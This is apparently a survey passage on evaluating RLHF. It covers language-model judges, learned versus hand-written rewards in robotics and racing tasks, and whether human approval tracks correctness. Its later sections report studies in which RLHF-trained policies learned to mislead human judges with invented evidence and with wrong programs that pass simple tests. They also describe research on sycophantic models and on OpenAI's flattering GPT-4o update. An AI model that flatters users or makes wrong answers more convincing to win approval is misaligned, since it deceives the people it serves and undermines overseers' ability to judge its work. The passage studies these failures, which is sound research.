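Human judgements are slow and expensive, and several of the newer experiments described earlier, including those by Wu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, used a language model as the judge. Liu and colleagues' results offer some support for this practice, since GPT-4 ranked their four policies in much the same order as the postgraduates did, although it declared far fewer ties.

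In the more recent *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on a reward that uses no human comparisons. Language models score each answer on criteria written for that prompt and on overall quality, and software checks requirements such as length. The study therefore doesn't test reward models fitted to preferences, but it does allow a comparison of human and language-model judges. Four language models and three non-experts judged 150 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the trained policy and one from the original, without knowing which was which.

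| Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four model judges, range | 57–62% | 23–27% | 15–17% | 70–74% | 77–81% |
| Majority of model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Three people, range | 45–55% | 34–47% | 8–11% | 69–72% | 83–85% |
| Majority of people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71.0% | 85.4% |

The model judges preferred the trained policy in a larger share of comparisons than people did, mainly because they called fewer ties. If ties count as half a win, the two groups nearly agree, and if ties are dropped, people favoured the trained policy slightly more. A paper that reports only wins can therefore make a model judge look biased when it only calls fewer ties.

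Ties also came about differently for the model judges and the people. Each model judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed. Such a tie may mean that the model tends to pick whichever answer comes first. The people saw each pair once, so a tie meant that they found the answers about equally good.

Weng and colleagues call the study small and not statistically powered, but it was large enough to support its main finding. People preferred the trained policy on 76 pairs and the original on 13, a gap far too large to be chance. With only 150 pairs, though, the human win rate has a margin of error of about five points, so the study could not detect a small bias in the model judges. The paper also gives only each judge's totals, and two judges with the same totals can still disagree about many individual pairs.

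The Chatbot Arena data shows that a model judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank systems well. Frick and colleagues compared model judges from 2024 against the same 16,038 votes, and newer judges may do better.

| Judge and source of its instructions | Matches single votes | Rank correlation, 20 models | Matches votes for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 67.7% | 0.96 | 52.7% |
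| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 0.97 | 52.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.85 | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 0.87 | 45.3% |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | 6.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking of the 20 models was noticeably worse with one set of instructions than with another, so validating a model judge shows only that it works with the instructions used. The last column covers pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. On these pairs, the model judges did worse than guessing or only a little better. Part of this is unavoidable, because longer answers usually won and any judge who takes that into account will do worse on the exceptions. It still matters for RLHF, which often makes answers longer, because a model judge that overrates length may score a policy as improved when people see no improvement.

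Collecting more judgements averages out random errors but not bias. If a model judge gives the wordier of two equally good policies a win rate of 55%, a hundred thousand more judgements will only make researchers more confident in the wrong result. A model judge is therefore safest when the difference between policies is much larger than the judge's likely bias, as in the comparison by Weng and colleagues. It is least safe for policies as closely matched as the nine on Chatbot Arena, where the best had an implied win rate of only 56% against the worst.

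Researchers can estimate a model judge's bias by having people judge some of the same pairs. Suppose the model judge picks the trained policy's response on 60% of 5,000 prompts. People judge a random 300 of these and pick the trained policy's response on 52%, while the model judge picks it on 59% of the same 300. The model judge's rate is therefore about seven points too high, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%.

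The correction removes the bias but may save little human effort. If people and the model judge each choose the trained policy about half the time and agree on a share $a$ of pairs, then even unlimited use of the model judge, with its verdicts given the best possible weight, reduces the number of human judgements needed by only

$$(2a - 1)^2$$

At 68% agreement, about what GPT-4o reached with single votes, the saving is 13%. At 90% agreement, it would be 64%. A developer can measure the agreement rate $a$ in a small trial before deciding how many people to recruit.

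Model judges remain useful when errors do little harm, such as in choosing which checkpoints to show people. The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and the policy, since otherwise it may have the same biases, and it should compare every pair in both orders. High agreement with people is not enough to qualify a model judge, because one that closely imitates them will also approve the wrong answers they approve.

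## Learned rewards against hand-written rewards in control tasks

The experiments so far mostly compared one learned reward with another. In robotics, games and driving, developers can also write the reward themselves, usually as a weighted sum of quantities such as speed, distance and collisions. Collecting preference comparisons is worthwhile only if the learned reward produces a better policy than a hand-written one or takes less work.

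### How well people write rewards

A reward that matches a task's goal exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that such rewards can be hard to learn from, so designers often use other rewards instead. The researchers observed experts designing rewards and found two common faults. The experts rated each state and action by how good it seemed on its own, although reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. They also adjusted their rewards to suit the learning algorithm they were using. In separate computational experiments, the researchers confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm and its settings.

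The game Hungry-Thirsty shows how the first fault arises. In the version used by Muslimani and colleagues, a creature lives on a 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible.

Hand-written rewards can favour the wrong behaviour even when each value looks sensible. For example, a designer might award 1 point for a step with neither hunger nor thirst, 0.5 for hunger alone and −1 for both. A policy that walks back and forth between food and water might spend 8 of every 20 steps with neither, 6 with hunger alone and 6 with both, which earns 5 points, or 0.25 per step. A policy that stays beside the water is thirsty about one step in ten and earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 per step, so training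 would favour this policy even though the creature never eats.

In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether 11 practitioners could pick the better of two rewards for this game. The rewards came from those people had written for Booth and colleagues, and the researchers deliberately included some that rated states in isolation. Participants could watch 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert". With only the reward functions and this ranking, they chose the better reward 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well each reward agrees with the expert's ranking, they were right 93% of the time. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95%.

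No person judged the trained policies. A reward counted as better if its policies spent more steps without hunger, and the expert's ranking came from the same measure. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a reward that matches a known goal when someone can reliably rank trajectories by that goal. Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one.

### Comparisons in place of the built-in reward

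Christiano and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that human comparisons could replace a hand-written reward in complex control tasks. They hid each task's hand-written reward from the policies and trained them on human comparisons instead, using 700 for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. They also trained some policies on comparisons made by a program that perfectly followed the hidden reward, and others directly on that reward. They used the same reward to measure the success of all the policies.

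On the robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the built-in reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than those trained on the built-in reward, even though that reward was also used to score them. A learned reward can be easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this one gave credit to behaviour that usually led to reward later, so the policy got useful feedback sooner.

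In the Ant task, labellers were asked to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot was standing upright, and the policy trained on their answers clearly beat the one trained on the program's answers. The built-in reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely passes another car. Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. This fits the earlier finding that people's comparisons reflect what a clip seems likely to lead to as well as what happens in it.

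Comparisons worked less well in several other games. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even a policy trained on the program's perfect answers never performed as well as one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, training on the program's answers eventually worked almost as well as training on the score, but the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The human results all come from single runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks, so small differences mean little.

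Unlike a fixed hand-written reward, a learned reward can also become outdated as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on endlessly.

Comparisons are most useful for a task that has no built-in reward. The researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and an Enduro car to keep level with other cars. They did the labelling themselves and published videos as evidence. In a 2017 post, *Gathering human feedback*, OpenAI showed a backflip learned from human feedback beside one trained on a reward function that took two hours to write, and called the one from the written reward less elegant. This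 favours comparisons, but the evidence is the developers' own judgement of a single behaviour.

Cost was not a serious obstacle. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Tuning a moon lander by hand

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-tuned and learned rewards in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a policy controls a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, including distance to the landing pad, tilt, fuel use, crashing and landing safely.

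Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tuned the eight weights to match the preferences of a domain expert, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change, five participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and the other six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward and counted how often the lander touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

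They also learned the eight weights directly from the expert's 148 comparisons, once with the usual Bradley-Terry loss (which they call cross-entropy) and once with a new loss called Soft-TAC. The last column of the table shows the rewards' agreement with the expert, as measured by the coefficient.

| Reward | Landing success (± standard error) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand (5 people) | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.68 |
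| Tuned by hand with the coefficient (6 people) | 0.63 ± 0.18 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| Learned with cross-entropy (10 runs) | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC (10 runs) | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Default reward of the simulation | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 |

Participants who saw the coefficient did significantly better (p = 0.042) and reported a workload about 30% lower. But the groups were small. Of the five people who didn't see it, four had rewards that never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth had a reward that succeeded 99% of the time. Of the six who did see it, three had rewards that succeeded at least 99% of the time. The test was also one-sided, so it checked only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

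Two people's weights rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and a third person's rewarded crashing. These three rewards had the lowest coefficients, between 0.24 and 0.42, and none produced a successful landing. The other eight people's rewards all had coefficients above 0.6, but their success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. A low coefficient was therefore a good sign of a serious mistake, but a high one did not ensure a good policy. Similarly, accuracy helps to reject bad reward models for language but does not identify the best.

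One participant gave a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing and set every other weight to zero. This reward agreed well with the expert (coefficient 0.73), but policies trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. The reward may have come too rarely for training to work well, and it was the same for safe landings on and off the pad.

Learning the weights did about as well as tuning them by hand with the coefficient. Weights learned with Soft-TAC did significantly better than weights people tuned without the coefficient (p = 0.04), but their lead over weights learned with cross-entropy could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Learning also took less work for the designer, since participants who tuned by hand changed their weights 44 to 50 times on average.

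The default reward, also written by hand, outperformed all the others. Its rankings matched the expert's less often than those of any learned reward, yet its policies always landed on the pad. This may partly be because the expert's comparisons and the success measure reflected different criteria. Some pairs showed two failures, and the expert preferred a quick crash to one where the lander wasted fuel by hovering first. Ranking such pairs correctly improves a reward's agreement with the expert but doesn't count towards success when only landings are measured. Nobody asked the expert to judge the final policies, so it is unknown whether the expert would have preferred the default reward's landings.

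### How Soft-TAC treats noisy labels

The coefficient counts how many pairs a reward orders correctly. Small changes to the weights usually leave this count unchanged, so training cannot improve it directly. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \text{average of } y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories, and $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. Because $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1, a pair ordered correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, and a pair ordered incorrectly by a wide margin adds almost 2. If there are no ties, the average approaches the coefficient as $\alpha$ grows.

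The two losses differ most on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. For $\alpha = 1$, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes the reward to change, depending on the margin by which the preferred trajectory leads.

| Margin | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Soft-TAC | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on the preference pairs that the reward model gets most wrong, whereas Soft-TAC produces almost none on them. Soft-TAC's small gradients help if those pairs are mislabeled, but they also make the reward model's confident mistakes harder to correct.

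Muslimani and colleagues also prove a result about noise. If the loss on a correctly labelled pair is $L$, flipping the label changes it to $2 - L$. When labels are wrong with probability $\eta$, the average loss is

$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2 - L) = (1 - 2\eta)L + 2\eta$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a smaller $L$ still gives a smaller average. Errors weaken a pair's influence but do not reverse it, even if error rates differ between pairs, so a reward that orders every pair correctly is still the best one. The proof assumes that such a reward exists and that $\alpha$ grows without limit. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

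The researchers illustrate the effect with five items that have feature values from 0 to 4. The reward is $w$ times the value. Four labels correctly prefer the higher of two neighbouring values, and a fifth wrongly prefers 2 to 4. Cross-entropy is lowest when $w$ is about 0.53, because a larger $w$ increases the loss on the wrong label. With Soft-TAC, $w$ was still increasing when training stopped, at about 2.3. Any positive $w$ puts all five items in the right order, so both versions would have the same best policy if this were the whole reward. The size of $w$ matters only when this term is weighed against other parts of the reward.

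Robustness to noise is also a drawback when people really disagree. In the earlier example, where 60% of people want short answers, cross-entropy puts short answers 0.41 ahead. Soft-TAC would maximise $0.6\tanh(d) - 0.4\tanh(d) = 0.2\tanh(d)$, where $d$ is the lead of the short answers. This keeps rising as $d$ grows, so the minority's choices, like labelling errors, do not limit the lead.

### Hopper and Reacher

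In two further tasks, Muslimani and colleagues learned rewards with neural networks instead of weighting known features. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward, and in Reacher, an arm should touch a target. Six people had rated videos of Hopper and seven had rated videos of Reacher. The researchers turned each person's ratings into thousands of pairs of videos and fitted separate reward models for each person. One person's ratings of 159 Reacher videos produced about 10,000 pairs, but these contain no more information than the ratings.

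| Task | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Reacher | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |

Higher returns are better in both tasks. Neither difference between the two losses was significant (p = 0.40 for Hopper and 0.055 for Reacher). Policies trained on either learned reward scored far below those trained on the built-in reward, which was also the measure of success. The raters did not judge the finished policies, so part of the gap may exist because their idea of good movement differed from what the built-in reward scores.

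The gap is still surprising, because Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the built-in reward on both tasks with 700 comparisons. They kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved, whereas Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed set of videos. That may explain much of the difference in results, though the studies also differed in their algorithms and other details.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

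Muslimani and colleagues then moved to *Gran Turismo 7*, a detailed racing simulator. In the first experiment, they wanted a policy that drives fast. They formed 1,429 pairs from 56 solo drives by the game's own computer drivers and marked the drive with the shorter lap time in each pair as preferred, so the data contained no human preferences. Training changed only one weight in the hand-written reward, the one for progress along the track.

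| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |

Soft-TAC was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure. As in the five-item example, pairs that the reward ranked wrongly held back cross-entropy but hardly affected Soft-TAC. The two learned rewards agreed almost equally well with the labels (coefficients of 0.965 and 0.97), but their policies' lap times differed by seven seconds. However, this result is weak evidence about whether designers need comparisons. The learned reward differs from the default by a single number, and an engineer who wanted faster laps could have tried a higher weight on progress. Nobody tested how well such a search would work.

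The second experiment was meant to produce aggressive and timid driving in races against 19 opponents. Experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them in small groups from most aggressive to most timid, based on behaviour such as collisions, leaving the track and overtaking. This gave 118 ranked pairs. Training then adjusted two weights, one for overtaking and one for avoiding collisions. The experiment used game statistics, not human judges, to measure how aggressive or timid the trained policies were. In the table, a final place of 0 is first and 19 is last.

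| Intended style | Reward | Collisions | Times off track | Overtaking attempts | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Soft-TAC | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive | Cross-entropy | 19.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive | Default | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Timid | Soft-TAC | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| Timid | Cross-entropy | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| Timid | Default | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.0 |

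The aggressive Soft-TAC policy left the track significantly more often than either the default or the cross-entropy policy, and it had significantly more collisions than the default. It did not overtake more or finish higher. The timid Soft-TAC policy differed significantly from the default on all four measures, but it did not differ significantly from the cross-entropy policy on any of them.

The default reward is the same in both halves of the table, yet its policies had 9.3 collisions in one and 4.4 in the other. Policies vary during training, and the researchers chose the saved versions that best showed the intended style. This selection explains some of the contrast between aggressive and timid driving, although the Soft-TAC policies differ much more than the default-reward policies do.

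The timid rewards also had negative coefficients, around −0.3, which means they ranked about two thirds of the pairs in the opposite order to the experts. They still produced timid driving, as intended. The researchers had fixed most of the reward and allowed no negative weights, so perhaps no available setting could fit the rankings well, but raising the penalty for collisions still made the policy more cautious.

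### Combining the two kinds of reward

Developers can also use comparisons to add what a hand-written reward leaves out. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. At each step the policy earned

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

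where $r_{\text{task}}$ is a hand-written reward for progress and safety, $r_{\text{human}}$ is learned from comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The comparisons covered 350 pairs of drives with the same start, goal and obstacles. Labellers also ticked reasons for each choice, such as a smoother path or a safer distance from obstacles, and the reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

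The policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5% of test drives, while the policy trained on the combined reward with $\lambda$ at 0.2 succeeded in 77.5%. The researchers report no significance test for the difference. They also compared several ways of training the learned part, including with a smoothing penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards. Three people then watched pairs of drives without knowing which policy had produced each, and picked the better drive.

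| Training of the learned part | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Chosen by people, λ = 0.1 | Chosen by people, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences alone had about the same success as the policy trained on the task reward. Learning from reasons as well as preferences helped, but smoothing helped at least as much and needs no extra labels.

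This is the only one of these experiments in which people compared the finished policies blind, but they probably did not compare them with a policy trained on the hand-written reward alone. Nayak and colleagues do not say which policies were paired. The three versions other than the preferences-only one won an average of 67% of comparisons at the lower weight and 76% at the higher one. The remaining 33% and 24% almost exactly match the preferences-only version's win rates, so people seem to have compared each of the other versions with that one. If so, the judgements show which way of learning the reward people liked best, but not whether they preferred the result to a policy trained without a learned reward.

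### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can also reduce the work of writing rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had one write reward functions for *Gran Turismo 7* from a short instruction to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the language model wrote ten rewards and the researchers trained policies on five of them. A second model, which can also process video, compared the policies in pairs and picked the best. One of the researchers then commented on that policy's driving, and the language model used the comments to write the next set of rewards.

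Experts had refined the hand-written reward for Sony's racing policy, GT Sophy, until the policy could beat top human players. Ma and colleagues repeated their procedure ten times, and three of the ten final policies finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When the language model wrote only one reward per round, one of ten did. The researcher's comments, though limited, contributed a great deal. Without them, one of the ten policies beat GT Sophy, but seven spent too much time hitting other cars or driving off the track.

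The evaluation used finishing places and limits on collisions and time off the track instead of human judges, although the researchers acknowledge that experts usually assess sportsmanship. The limits came from GT Sophy's own worst results, so it could not fail them, which gave it an advantage.

Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drives by some of the partly trained policies, as a check on the model that picked the best policy. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, while they agreed with each other 79% of the time. This supports using the model to choose among candidates, but nobody asked these players whether they preferred the final policies to GT Sophy.

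The researchers also used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training. They later found that it took about 100 comparisons or more for the coefficient to be clearly better than chance at predicting which of two rewards would produce the preferred policy. Each run collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little.

Ma and colleagues used the same procedure to produce policies that race in reverse or drift through corners, with a single run for each. Like the backflip, these behaviours are easy to recognise and hard to specify, but a written instruction with some comments was enough to produce them. Nobody has trained the same behaviours from human comparisons, so it is unclear which approach would please people more or take less of their time.

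## Checking that approval tracks what stakeholders want

A policy can win most blind comparisons and still fail the people it is meant to serve. Judges may lack the time or knowledge to notice that an answer is wrong. Researchers can check for this by including questions with known answers. Judges may also like an answer because it flatters them, and an expert or someone with no stake in the matter is more likely to notice the flattery. When judges rate advice before anyone has acted on it, researchers can ask them again once the outcome is known.

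### Wrong answers that judges approve

Suppose a policy answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, and judges approve a share $t$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If the policy is right half the time, and judges approve 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its approval rate is 55%. If further training leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 67.5%. A developer who sees only the approval rate will think the policy has improved.

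Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who flipped labels to compare reward models.) They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, the policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (automatic checks of its output). Each problem had 34 tests on average.

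The researchers used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they fitted a task-specific reward model to careful human evaluations of answers and arguments, and a general one to preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

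Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
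|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their error rate also rose by more than their approval did, which means they accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. If correctness stayed exactly the same, accepted wrong answers account for about 10.8 points of the increase in errors and rejected right answers for about 4.8. Training had made the answers harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

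Judges' comments help explain why. Policies invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards their inventions were more convincing, such as a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. Arguments for wrong answers also contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs became more complicated, so judges relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, since judges used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

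As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. These policies became more accurate, and judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. The problem therefore came mainly from the original rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How far the result extends

The programming result is the easiest to challenge. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass them, whether or not its programs work. The experiment shows what can happen when people's checking habits become the reward, but not that a reward model fitted to people's comparisons would have the same effect.

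The question-answering experiments did use learned rewards, but another weakness is that the policy and the task-specific reward model may not have been given the passage. The paper lists their inputs as the question and the options. If that list is complete, the policy often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Producing better arguments would then have been the main way to get more reward. A policy given the passage might have improved its accuracy too.

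The three-minute limit forced judges to skim, since most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to careful expert review, but a fair one to casual voting, which Wen and colleagues say often takes about a minute. They also acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, did not compare judges of different ability, and asked only whether each answer was right.

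The sampling adds some uncertainty to the figures for approval and error. The researchers chose 200 of the 250 questions from cases where the policy was right both before and after RLHF or wrong both times. The other 50 represented all the cases where correctness had changed. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full dataset, so the approval and error figures depend heavily on a few judgements. The figures for wrong answers approved are not affected, because they come only from questions that the policy got wrong both times.

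A developer can use questions with known answers to correct an approval rate. Rearranging the formula gives

$$c = \frac{\text{approval} - f}{t - f}$$

The developer measures $t$ and $f$ on questions with known answers and then uses them to estimate accuracy on similar questions without known answers. But $f$ has to be measured on the trained policy's own answers. In the example above, the old value of 40% would give an accuracy of (67.5 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 92%, when the true figure is 50%. The new value of 65% gives the correct figure, but no correction can recover much from the verdicts of judges who can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between $t$ and $f$ is now five points, so an error of one point in the approval rate would shift the estimate by 20 points.

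Software may not be able to replace the judges either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. In earlier work, it was almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was not much better than guessing on their own policies.

### Answers people like because they agree

Language models often agree with users, flatter them or tell them they behaved well, even when criticism would be more useful. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. It is harder to test for than factual error because a question about a quarrel with a friend, for example, has no reference answer to check the response against.

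*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had judged that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran two experiments to see how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read either a sycophantic answer or one that matched the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how ratings in the sycophantic group differed from those in the other group.

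| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A comparison based on their ratings would have favoured it, and so would a reward model fitted to those ratings. The ratings also left out an important stakeholder, the other person in the conflict, whom the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention.

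The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody heard the other side of the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, so some may have made up with the other person anyway.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model that differed only in their standing instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The table shows how three of the four did on standard tests.

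| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In two further studies, each person used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions (200 people) or to get feedback on emails they had written (198 people). Both groups found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without special instructions, but with about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

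The accuracy figures come from a factual quiz, while the participants discussed subjects such as a four-day working week or asked for help with a complaint, so these results do not show people rejecting correct answers. Their ratings show that the manner that helped the model resist pressure in the quiz was unpopular in conversation. In the email study, a model judge found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails, so the less popular feedback was apparently no less useful.

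Other studies suggest that people like agreement only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings improved as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) quotes a participant who compared an agent that always agreed to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Judges may penalise flattery they notice but reward agreement they mistake for good judgement. If so, comparisons will miss milder sycophancy.

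Researchers can check for flattery without an answer key by giving the policy two descriptions of the same conflict, one from each person's point of view. If both people get the answer that they did nothing wrong, at least one of those answers is probably flattery. Naveed and Fain included such pairs in their tests. People outside the conflict can also judge the answers, since they have nothing to gain from hearing that the user was right.

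### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model passed the company's own checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used feedback, remembered earlier conversations and drew on recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

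Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

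Over the following weekend, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions before release.

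OpenAI published no figures and did not report retraining the model without the users' ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those ratings contributed. Its account also doesn't show how many users disliked the new version, because OpenAI judged the model against its own written standards, which discourage sycophancy. The episode does show that a model can do well in offline tests and win real users' approval, and its developer can still withdraw it within days.

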